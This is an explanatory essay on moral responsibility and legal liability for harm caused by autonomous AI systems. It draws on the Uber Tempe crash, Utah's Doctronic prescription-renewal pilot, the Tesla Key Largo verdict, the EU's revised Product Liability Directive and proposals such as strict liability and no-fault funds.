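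Licensing the system focuses effort on tests that can reveal patterns no individual reviewer would see. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that detects cancer in tissue samples. Device law already requires the developer to demonstrate the software's clinical validity and monitor its safety, so MedTech Europe argues that a separate AI approval would duplicate this work without making patients safer. The association represents companies that would save money, but its point about duplication is reasonable. It is less convincing on human oversight, because the Medical Device Regulation has no oversight requirement that an AI approval could duplicate. Licensing tests are also unlikely to reveal rare harms, and nobody can test every way a hospital might use a general-purpose model.

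Forbidding autonomy is the easiest approach to understand and often the easiest to enforce, since an inspector doesn't have to judge how attentive a reviewer was. It makes most sense where a failure could be fatal and the user would struggle to notice it, as when a suicidal person talks to a therapy chatbot. Lawmakers can also lift a ban once there is better evidence. But a ban makes that evidence harder to collect, at least locally, and it does nothing for people who can't get human care. Someone in Illinois who faces a three-month wait for a therapist may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that no clinician has tested for therapy.

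## Is anyone to blame when an autonomous system does harm?

Suppose a man with diabetes gets a healthy result from retinal screening software, then loses much of his sight before his next screening. The developer tested the software properly and published its error rate. The clinic followed the instructions, and nobody looked at the photographs because the regulator had authorised the software for use without a clinician. A court might still award him money, but he may also want to know whether anyone did wrong. A responsibility gap exists when someone should answer for a harm but no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

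### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that it is unfair to hold people responsible for an outcome unless they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for using it. If the machine doesn't work as described, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

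Learning systems disrupt this arrangement. A programmer who writes every line of a program can check and correct it, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that nobody can read directly. Some systems also keep learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in a tower block and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

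*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict everything it will learn. The commander's orders influence its choices but don't determine them. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow therefore thinks there may be nobody to hold responsible.

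The combined argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control over its cause.
2. The developers of a learning system can't foresee or control its particular decisions.
3. The people who deploy it can't either.
4. The machine can't be to blame.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So nobody is to blame for some of the harm that learning systems do.
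7. It is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be to blame for the deaths it typically causes.

Matthias defends the argument as far as step 6. He expects society to keep using these machines, and wants morality and law to adapt. Sparrow adds step 7 and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

It is reasonable to blame people only if they had foresight and control, but they can have both well before the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash but is still to blame for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, a developer who skipped an important test could be to blame for an error years later.

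Developers and deployers can't foresee a system's individual decisions, but they can often foresee the overall pattern. The trial of IDx-DR, for example, gave an estimate of how many patients the system would fail, though nobody could say which ones. Matthias replies that such a statistic can't settle who is responsible, because it doesn't guarantee that the machine won't make errors. That doesn't seem to follow, since we blame a driver who speeds past a school for taking the risk, even though the driver doesn't know which child might run out.

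The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's idea that there would be nobody to punish, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. Sparrow answers by comparing such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility. That comparison may suit a future robot with goals of its own, but retinal software is closer to long-range artillery, for which Sparrow agrees an officer can be held responsible.

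Step 7 is also harder to defend outside war. Sparrow bases it on the respect that armies owe the people they kill. In medicine, a carefully tested drug may cause a rare side effect that is nobody's fault, and few people think that makes the drug wrong to prescribe.

### Can someone fill the gap?

One way to fill the gap is to blame people for accepting the risk. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will miss, and a developer who releases screening software knows that it will miss some cases of disease. This works well if the developer hid a weakness or released the software too early. But if everyone involved took a reasonable risk, it doesn't help in the case of the man who lost his sight. The software may even have been better than the care he would otherwise have received, in which case it is hard to say what the developer should have done differently.

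Someone could also agree in advance to answer for whatever the system does, as the master of a ship does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already gives armies a suitable arrangement by distributing responsibility among people at different levels. Such a role gives victims someone to question and gives that person a reason to look for problems early. But agreeing to answer for a harm doesn't make it your fault. Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish an officer for something they couldn't control. A Utah doctor whose name is on an AI renewal could explain how the system works and apologise for a mistake, but it would be harder to justify blaming the doctor for a case they never saw.

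It also seems sensible to blame the company, because it can collect information that no single employee has and can change its policies. Dozens of employees may each make a small, defensible decision, and together those decisions may produce a dangerous product. But Sparrow's test for punishment requires the capacity to suffer, and a company can't suffer any more than a robot can. If we can blame companies anyway, his reason for not blaming machines is weaker than it seems. Blaming the company also leaves open which of its people did wrong, and a fine may fall on shareholders and staff who had no part in the decision.

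Finally, some harms may be accidents. Matthias describes a technician who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm while controlling it remotely with a signal delay of 20 minutes. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Some errors by autonomous systems are probably like this. But a clinic chose to stop reading the photographs, and a developer chose how much disease the software could miss. Someone needs to examine those choices before calling the result an accident.

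### Meaningful human control

Preventing gaps in responsibility would be better than arguing about them afterwards. Campaigners and diplomats who wanted to limit autonomous weapons began calling for "meaningful human control", often without defining it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

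Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system's behaviour should have changed to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

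To satisfy the tracking condition, retinal screening software should refer a diseased eye whichever camera took the photograph. If it had learned to associate one type of camera with disease, because a hospital with very ill patients used that type, it might score well in a trial and still fail this condition. The software should also reject a photograph that is too blurred to judge. Doctors should be able to have the referral threshold changed if they decide that missed disease matters more than unnecessary referrals.

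People can disagree about which reasons are relevant, and the tracking condition can't settle that disagreement. For example, a clinic's manager may want fewer referrals to save money, while patients want to keep their sight.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The same person has to meet both requirements, though being in a position to understand these things is enough. Suppose an engineer knows how often a clinic's screening software misses disease but assumes that the clinic will answer for it. The clinic's medical director accepts that responsibility but believes the software misses almost nothing. Each meets only one requirement, so there is a gap in responsibility. The clinic could close it by training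 the director properly.

These conditions don't require anyone to approve each result. A medical director who understands the software, limits it to suitable patients and checks its record could have meaningful control without seeing any of the photographs, while a nurse who clicks "accept" on every result might have none. Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for cars that can't deal safely with cyclists, and a clinic could use only one type of camera for the same reason.

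The account's weakness is that it doesn't say how much understanding is enough. A doctor could probably learn what matters about a screening tool that does one job. Even the developers of a general-purpose model can't anticipate much of what it will do, so a strict standard might rule out most uses of it, while a short course would satisfy a lax one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that control doesn't guarantee good conduct, since someone fully in control of a system could use it to do something terrible.

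### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, the wrong person getting most of the blame may be a greater risk than nobody getting it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

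One of Elish's cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut, partly because an indicator light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. A few famous accidents like this show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

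| Seconds before impact | Car | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency but holds back from braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
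| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't infer that she was crossing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

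Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, the software wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the safety driver to brake in those cases, but the software gave no warning when the delay began.

Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

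The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed she hadn't touched it for about 19 minutes. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

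Uber had put two people in each test car, then removed one. A camera filmed the remaining driver, but the company rarely checked the recordings. This driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control and had received an award for her performance a few months earlier.

The NTSB, which investigates causes and doesn't assign blame, named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

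Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* states that she also bore the civil liability, but Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

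Several people could have acted differently and had good reason to, so this wasn't a responsibility gap. The driver chose to watch television, so she wasn't quite the powerless operator that Elish describes, and she deserved some of the blame. But her lapse was deadly partly because Uber had removed the other safeguards. After the crash, the company brought back the second employee, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It could have done much of this beforehand, and people had known for decades that operators lose attention when monitoring a system.

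### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the public may also blame the machine too little in crashes like this one. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

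People seem to judge machines more harshly when no human shares the driving. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared automated cars with human drivers in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021). Participants considered how difficult the situation was, but blamed the automated cars more regardless.

People's expectations of the machine also matter. In a 2015 experiment by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, participants considered an emergency in which sacrificing one person would save several others. They expected the sacrifice more strongly from a robot than from a human, and blamed the robot more than the human for not making it.

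If these results hold outside the laboratory, a company could attract less blame for faulty software by putting a person beside it. Whether they hold is very uncertain, because the participants were reading short invented stories. A juror who spent weeks hearing evidence about Uber's braking software might judge differently. The experiments also measure whom people blame, which may not be who deserves it.

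### A person as cover

Involving a person more deeply can make responsibility harder to assign. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* compares arrangements in which a person can only stop the system, makes one decision at the end, or exchanges information with it throughout. If a doctor approves a finished diagnosis, everyone knows who approved it, but the doctor may have seen only a conclusion or a score, with little idea how the system reached it.

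When the doctor and the system work through a case together, the doctor sees more of the intermediate steps and has more chances to correct them. But it is difficult to tell whose contribution caused a mistake, so responsibility can be easiest to assign under the arrangement that makes the system hardest to understand. For example, one of the doctor's answers may have changed the system's next question, which then changed what the doctor noticed.

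*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* calls this trade-off unavoidable, which is probably too strong. Investigators could rerun the software with one of the doctor's answers changed to see whether the diagnosis changes. They couldn't do the same with the doctor, so some uncertainty would remain. A hospital that wants the benefits of close cooperation may have to accept that blame will sometimes be shared.

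An organization can keep a person in the process who makes no real difference. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without telling them what the human can see, when they can intervene or whether intervening has any effect. They cite Ben Green's argument that oversight policies can let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

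An organisation might also add a person to the decision process to escape the EU's limits on solely automated decisions. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Wilson and colleagues don't measure how common humanwashing is, and an ineffective reviewer isn't proof of bad faith. A hospital may sincerely believe that its doctors are catching the system's errors. But if it has never checked whether they do and then blames a doctor for missing one, the doctor has good reason to object.

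## Who is legally liable for the harm?

A court can make someone pay for an injury without deciding that they deserve moral blame. An injured person can usually seek compensation by claiming that someone was negligent, that a professional fell below the standard of their profession, that a product was defective, or that an employer is liable for harm its staff caused. Judges and lawmakers developed these four types of claim before software could prescribe a drug, and few courts have applied them to a system that acts without human approval.

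### A renewal that goes wrong

Suppose a man in Utah takes apixaban to prevent blood clots and asks Doctronic's AI to renew it. He mentions that his stools have been black for a week. Black stools can be a sign of stomach bleeding, but iron tablets, which he takes, can also cause them. The AI attributes the black stools to the iron and renews the apixaban for 90 days. Two weeks later he is in hospital with a severe bleed.

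Doctronic developed the AI and also runs the service, so it is both developer and deployer. If a hospital had bought the software from another company, the patient could have sued either the hospital or that company. He could also sue the doctor whose name is on the prescription and the pharmacist who dispensed the tablets.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The man would have to show that a defendant owed him a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused his injury. American courts sometimes judge what is reasonable with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

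B < P × L.

Suppose passing the case to a doctor costs $20, one in 50 patients who give these answers is bleeding, and a doctor would prevent a $50,000 loss in each case of bleeding. Then the expected loss from not escalating (P × L) is $1,000, far more than the $20 cost of escalating, so failing to escalate looks careless.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the negligence formula often doesn't work for AI. Nobody can estimate the probability of an error that nobody foresaw. If a hospital uses software because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, the burden of having a doctor verify its results is practically infinite. Courts may then infer from the accident itself that someone must have been careless.

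That is a serious problem when a failure is obscure, but less so here, because black stools are a well-known warning sign in someone taking a blood thinner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed them among the signs that Doctronic should ask about and pass to a doctor, so the company could hardly call the danger unforeseeable.

### Malpractice, products and employers

In a malpractice claim, the court compares the professional's conduct with that of a reasonably competent member of the same profession, usually with the help of expert witnesses. If a doctor read about the black stools and approved the drug anyway, as could happen in the pilot's first phase, the case would be a fairly ordinary malpractice claim.

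In the later phases, the named doctor may never see the case. The man would then have to argue that the doctor set a poor protocol or supervised the AI badly. An expert could easily describe how a competent doctor responds to black stools, but there is little established practice for supervising an AI that prescribes under a doctor's name.

Product liability concerns the product's safety, so in principle the man wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. American courts developed it mainly for physical goods and have disagreed about whether it covers software, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead. Even if the AI is a product, he would probably have to show that a safer design was feasible. He could suggest one that escalates every possible sign of bleeding, but Doctronic could reply that this would delay the drug for many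 people who need it, some of whom might have strokes.

A regulator's approval can also block claims against a manufacturer. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims against makers of medical devices that have the FDA's full premarket approval. Someone injured by an approved automatic defibrillator might therefore have to show that the manufacturer departed from what the FDA had approved. Doctronic cannot use this defence because its AI does not have that approval.

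An employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees cause through negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. A clinic whose nurse carelessly ignored the black stools would be liable in this way. If the clinic replaces the nurse with software that makes the same mistake, there may be no negligent employee, and the patient would then have to show that the clinic itself was careless in choosing or monitoring the software.

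The pharmacist is the least likely of the four to be liable. Utah's courts have generally protected pharmacists who correctly fill a valid prescription, reasoning that the prescriber has weighed the risks for that patient. That reasoning is weaker if no doctor looked at the case. Pharmacists also know which renewals come from the AI and can query them. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the argument that a pharmacist knows which medicines a patient is collecting and can take a blood pressure reading, which the AI can't do. But in this case nobody told the pharmacist about the stools.

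| Defendant | The patient's best argument | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic as developer | A safer design would have escalated the case | The court doesn't treat the AI as a product, or accepts that the safer design would harm others |
| Doctronic as deployer | It didn't check how the AI handled signs of bleeding | Its monitoring was reasonable, and no employee was careless |
| Named prescriber | They approved the renewal, or set a poor protocol | They never saw the case, and experts disagree about how to supervise an AI |
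| Pharmacist | They could have queried an AI renewal | Nothing they knew pointed to a bleed |

### Where the proof fails

The man must also show that the renewal caused his injury. He has a good argument, because apixaban wears off within days and a doctor might well have stopped the drug. Doctronic could still argue that he was already bleeding and would have ended up in hospital anyway.

Causation is much harder to prove when a flaw slightly increases a risk that patients already face. Suppose 10,000 patients take a blood thinner and 2% of them would have a serious bleed in a year with good care. A flaw in the AI raises that to 3%, so 300 patients bleed instead of 200, and nobody can tell which 100 were injured by the flaw. The chance that the flaw caused any one patient's bleed is one in three, but a civil court normally requires a patient to show that it more likely than not did. All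 300 could lose their cases, even though everyone agrees that the flaw caused 100 of the injuries.

He would also need records. Doctronic must log each of the AI system's decision points and keep the logs available for review. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempted the AI from the usual telehealth duty to create medical records and make them available to the patient. He may have to start a legal claim to find out why the AI accepted his explanation, even though he needs that information to decide whether a claim is worth making.

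Utah divides fault by percentage, and each defendant generally pays only its own share. If a jury put 40% of the fault on a doctor who had no insurance or savings, the injured patient couldn't normally recover that 40% from Doctronic.

### What Doctronic's patients agree to

Utah's agreement with Doctronic relaxes some of the state's own enforcement but expressly allows anyone harmed by the AI to seek any available remedy from the company. The state's promise not to discipline named prescribers doesn't protect them from lawsuits, so a doctor could keep their licence and still lose a malpractice case over the same prescription renewal.

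Doctors may also lose their protection from discipline if they deal directly with another health care provider, for example by taking a pharmacist's call about a worrying prescription renewal. The state presumably wanted doctors who get involved to meet ordinary professional standards. But the state relies on such calls as a safeguard, so it would be unfortunate if the rule discouraged doctors from taking them.

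Doctronic's terms of service originally gave patients far less protection than the state's agreement did. In them, the company declared that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May 2026 memorandum, the state's AI office objected that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed without replacement, the denial of a doctor–patient relationship deleted for AI renewals, and the damages cap lifted for claims about those renewals.

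Doctronic had made most of these changes by late June, and its *Terms of Service* no longer contained the malpractice clause. The State of Utah later listed the new terms among its improvements to the pilot. The table compares the original terms with those in place in November 2026.

| | Terms the state objected to | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Company denied all liability | Denial removed |
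| Doctor–patient relationship | Denied | Exists between the patient and the named doctor |
| Most the company will pay over a renewal | $200 or six months of fees | The limits of the relevant insurance |

The new terms are a large improvement, but Doctronic replaced the cap instead of removing it. The terms don't state the insurance limits, so patients can't tell how much protection they have. The new cap also applies to the company's "aggregate liability" for such claims, which could mean that all injured patients share one sum. If the limit were $1 million and a faulty update injured ten people who each lost $500,000, they might get only $100,000 each. The terms recognise that some liability can't legally be limited, so a court might not enforce the cap.

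Under the November terms, each renewal also counts as the practice of medicine by the named doctor, whether or not that doctor reviews it. This helps patients by giving them a professional who owes them a duty of care. It also puts the doctor in an awkward position, because the ceiling limits what the company pays and doesn't mention the doctor's own liability. A doctor considering this role should therefore want good insurance and real influence over the AI's protocol.

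Patients who use the service also agree to settle most disputes through individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. They can opt out within 30 days of registering or first agreeing to the terms, but a patient who has a bleed in the third month is too late to do so. They give up the right to join a class action as well, which matters most when a flaw causes many modest injuries, because few people would bring a costly claim alone.

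The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies in its pilots to carry insurance against harm from AI or set aside their own money to cover it. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* states that the company has malpractice insurance. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello says courts have not decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to. If patients' claims go to private arbitration, courts may not get to rule on this for a long time.

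### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would make parts of the man's case easier, if an EU country allowed a service like Doctronic's. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

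An injured person would have to show that the AI was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If he presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose what it knew and hand over the logs.

The court would presume that the AI was defective if:

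- the developer failed to disclose evidence that the court had ordered it to produce
- the AI broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the AI obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A further presumption helps people whose cases are too technical to prove in full. According to Htin, the court must presume causation if the AI's complexity makes the causal link excessively difficult to explain. The patient must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

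These rules would help most where the developer has the evidence and the patient has almost none. They might not help the 300 patients in the earlier example because, for each of them, the flaw probably did not cause the harm. It is also unclear when a 1% error rate makes an AI defective. A developer may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect while the developer controlled the product, although countries can restrict that defence. But the developer couldn't use its terms of service to limit its liability under the directive, as Doctronic tries to do with its insurance ceiling.

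The presumption about safety rules will become more useful to patients in August 2028, when the AI Act's human oversight duties begin to apply to high-risk medical devices. A patient could then argue that a device broke a safety rule because its design made human oversight impossible.

The directive mainly covers companies that make or supply products, so a claim that a hospital supervised its AI carelessly still depends on national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier in such cases to obtain evidence and to link a defendant's fault to what the AI did. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that no replacement is planned. A patient may therefore find it easier to sue the company that wrote the software than a hospital that ignored the software's warnings.

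### Drivers in Britain and Florida

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. A company must apply for authorisation and take on that responsibility. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for its driving. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance, and must take over if the car gives them proper warning. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

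The regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and withholding important safety information can be a crime. Under an earlier law from 2018, an insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore gets compensation without having to investigate the software, and the insurer, which has more money and expertise, can pursue the claim against the manufacturer.

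The government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The law won't protect drivers using ordinary driver assistance.

A jury divided responsibility between Tesla and a driver for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The driver, who had Autopilot switched on, dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Tesla went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

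In August 2025 a federal jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court could still change it.

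The Florida verdict shows that companies can't count on the supervising human to take all the blame. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with the victim's family, and only the safety driver faced criminal charges. The Florida jury found the driver mostly at fault but also awarded punitive damages, so Tesla had to pay far more than its share of the compensation. The waiver of punitive damages in Doctronic's terms could therefore matter a great deal if a court upholds it.

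The case also depended on evidence that was hard to get. Tesla said it couldn't find important data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data. Few injured people could afford such an expert.

Britain's approach makes it clearer to drivers whether they may read a book at the wheel. The American approach lets a jury consider everything the company and the driver did, but nobody knows who is liable until years after the crash. To prevent some of the confusion that the Florida lawyers described, Britain has also made it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself.

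### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

One proposal is to make developers pay for the harm their autonomous systems cause, even if they took reasonable care. The company behind the retinal screening software IDx-DR has accepted something close to this by taking responsibility for the software's performance and carrying malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has supported the same principle for autonomous medical AI since 2019, because developers are best placed to manage the risk.

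Strict liability gives a developer a reason to fix problems even when victims could not prove negligence. Suppose an AI handles a million renewals a year and seriously injures 100 patients, who lose an average of $200,000 each. A $5 million safety improvement would halve the number of injuries. If the developer had to pay for every injury, the improvement would reduce its payments by $10 million a year. If it had to pay only when victims proved negligence, and one in ten could, it would pay $2 million a year without the improvement, so leaving the problem alone would cost less than fixing it.

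Buyers can also learn something about a product from a company's willingness to accept liability for it. Bauer argues that a promise to pay for failures can be informative in a way that a persuasive report no longer is, now that AI makes such reports easy to write. A company that knows its software is poor would find the promise expensive. However, the promise is credible only up to the amount the company could pay.

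The main drawback of strict liability for AI is that it could favour more dangerous humans. Suppose an AI handling prescription renewals injured 100 patients, while doctors handling the same renewals would injure 200, but only 40 through provable negligence. The AI's developer would pay for all 100 injuries and the doctors for 40, although the AI was twice as safe. The developer might then raise its prices or leave the market, and more patients would be hurt. Applying strict liability to both would be fairer, but it would mean changing malpractice law for every doctor.

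Htin also worries that strict liability would discourage open-source developers and work poorly for systems that change after release. The concern about open-source developers is reasonable, and the EU's exception partly addresses it. The concern about later changes is less convincing, since a developer that has to pay for every failure has a strong reason to keep monitoring its product.

Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay for harm even if a small developer goes bankrupt. It could also improve safety, because an insurer can charge less to a company that adds a worthwhile precaution. Insurers also see claims from many companies, so they may notice a pattern that one company would miss or hide.

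This works only if insurers can estimate the risk, and like regulators, they have little evidence about rare disasters. Some have responded by excluding generative AI from their cover, and Bauer dates an important set of exclusions to January 2026. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban the product. If premiums didn't depend on safety, developers would have less reason to be careful than if they paid for injuries themselves.

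### Funds and a duty to make oversight possible

A no-fault fund would pay injured people without requiring proof of negligence or a defect. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax on each dose, and New Zealand's public scheme covers many injuries from medical treatment. With the figures above, a fund for AI renewals would need about $20 per renewal to cover $20 million of losses, and more to cover its running costs.

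A compensation fund could help the patients who bled even if nobody could tell which injuries the flaw had caused. It could, for example, pay all 300 patients a third of their losses, or pay them in full at greater cost. Companies might also report failures more openly if doing so didn't expose them to lawsuits. But if every developer paid the same levy, a careless one would save nothing by improving. The fund could charge more to companies with worse records, though new companies would have little record to judge.

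Another proposal, from Htin, would treat a deployer as negligent if it assigned a person to oversee an AI system without designing the work around what people can actually do. Deployers would also have to train overseers to recognise failures. Htin cites a 2021 airliner crash in Indonesia, in which the pilots didn't notice for several minutes that a faulty automatic throttle was producing uneven engine thrust.

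In the apixaban case, a court would ask what the reviewing doctor could see and how long they had. If Doctronic's doctor had two minutes to read the conversation, it would be fair to expect them to notice the black stools. If they had five seconds and a summary that left the stools out, the company should bear most of the liability. This approach would give companies a reason to improve a useless review or stop pretending it protects anyone. It would also be fairer to doctors, who may face a lawsuit whether they approve the drug or refuse it.

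Htin would hold developers to a similar duty. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks. The patient would not have to explain a neural network. But developers might concentrate on producing the right documents, and a company can follow a risk management process carefully and still release a dangerous product. Htin also assumes that developers can cheaply make their systems easier to understand, although explanations have done little to help clinicians notice errors.

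The duty to make oversight workable also has a loophole, because failing to do the impossible isn't normally negligence. A company could argue that no doctor could have caught the error and that nobody was therefore at fault. Courts would have to treat an impossible review as the company's failure, because otherwise a company could strengthen its defence by designing a worse review.
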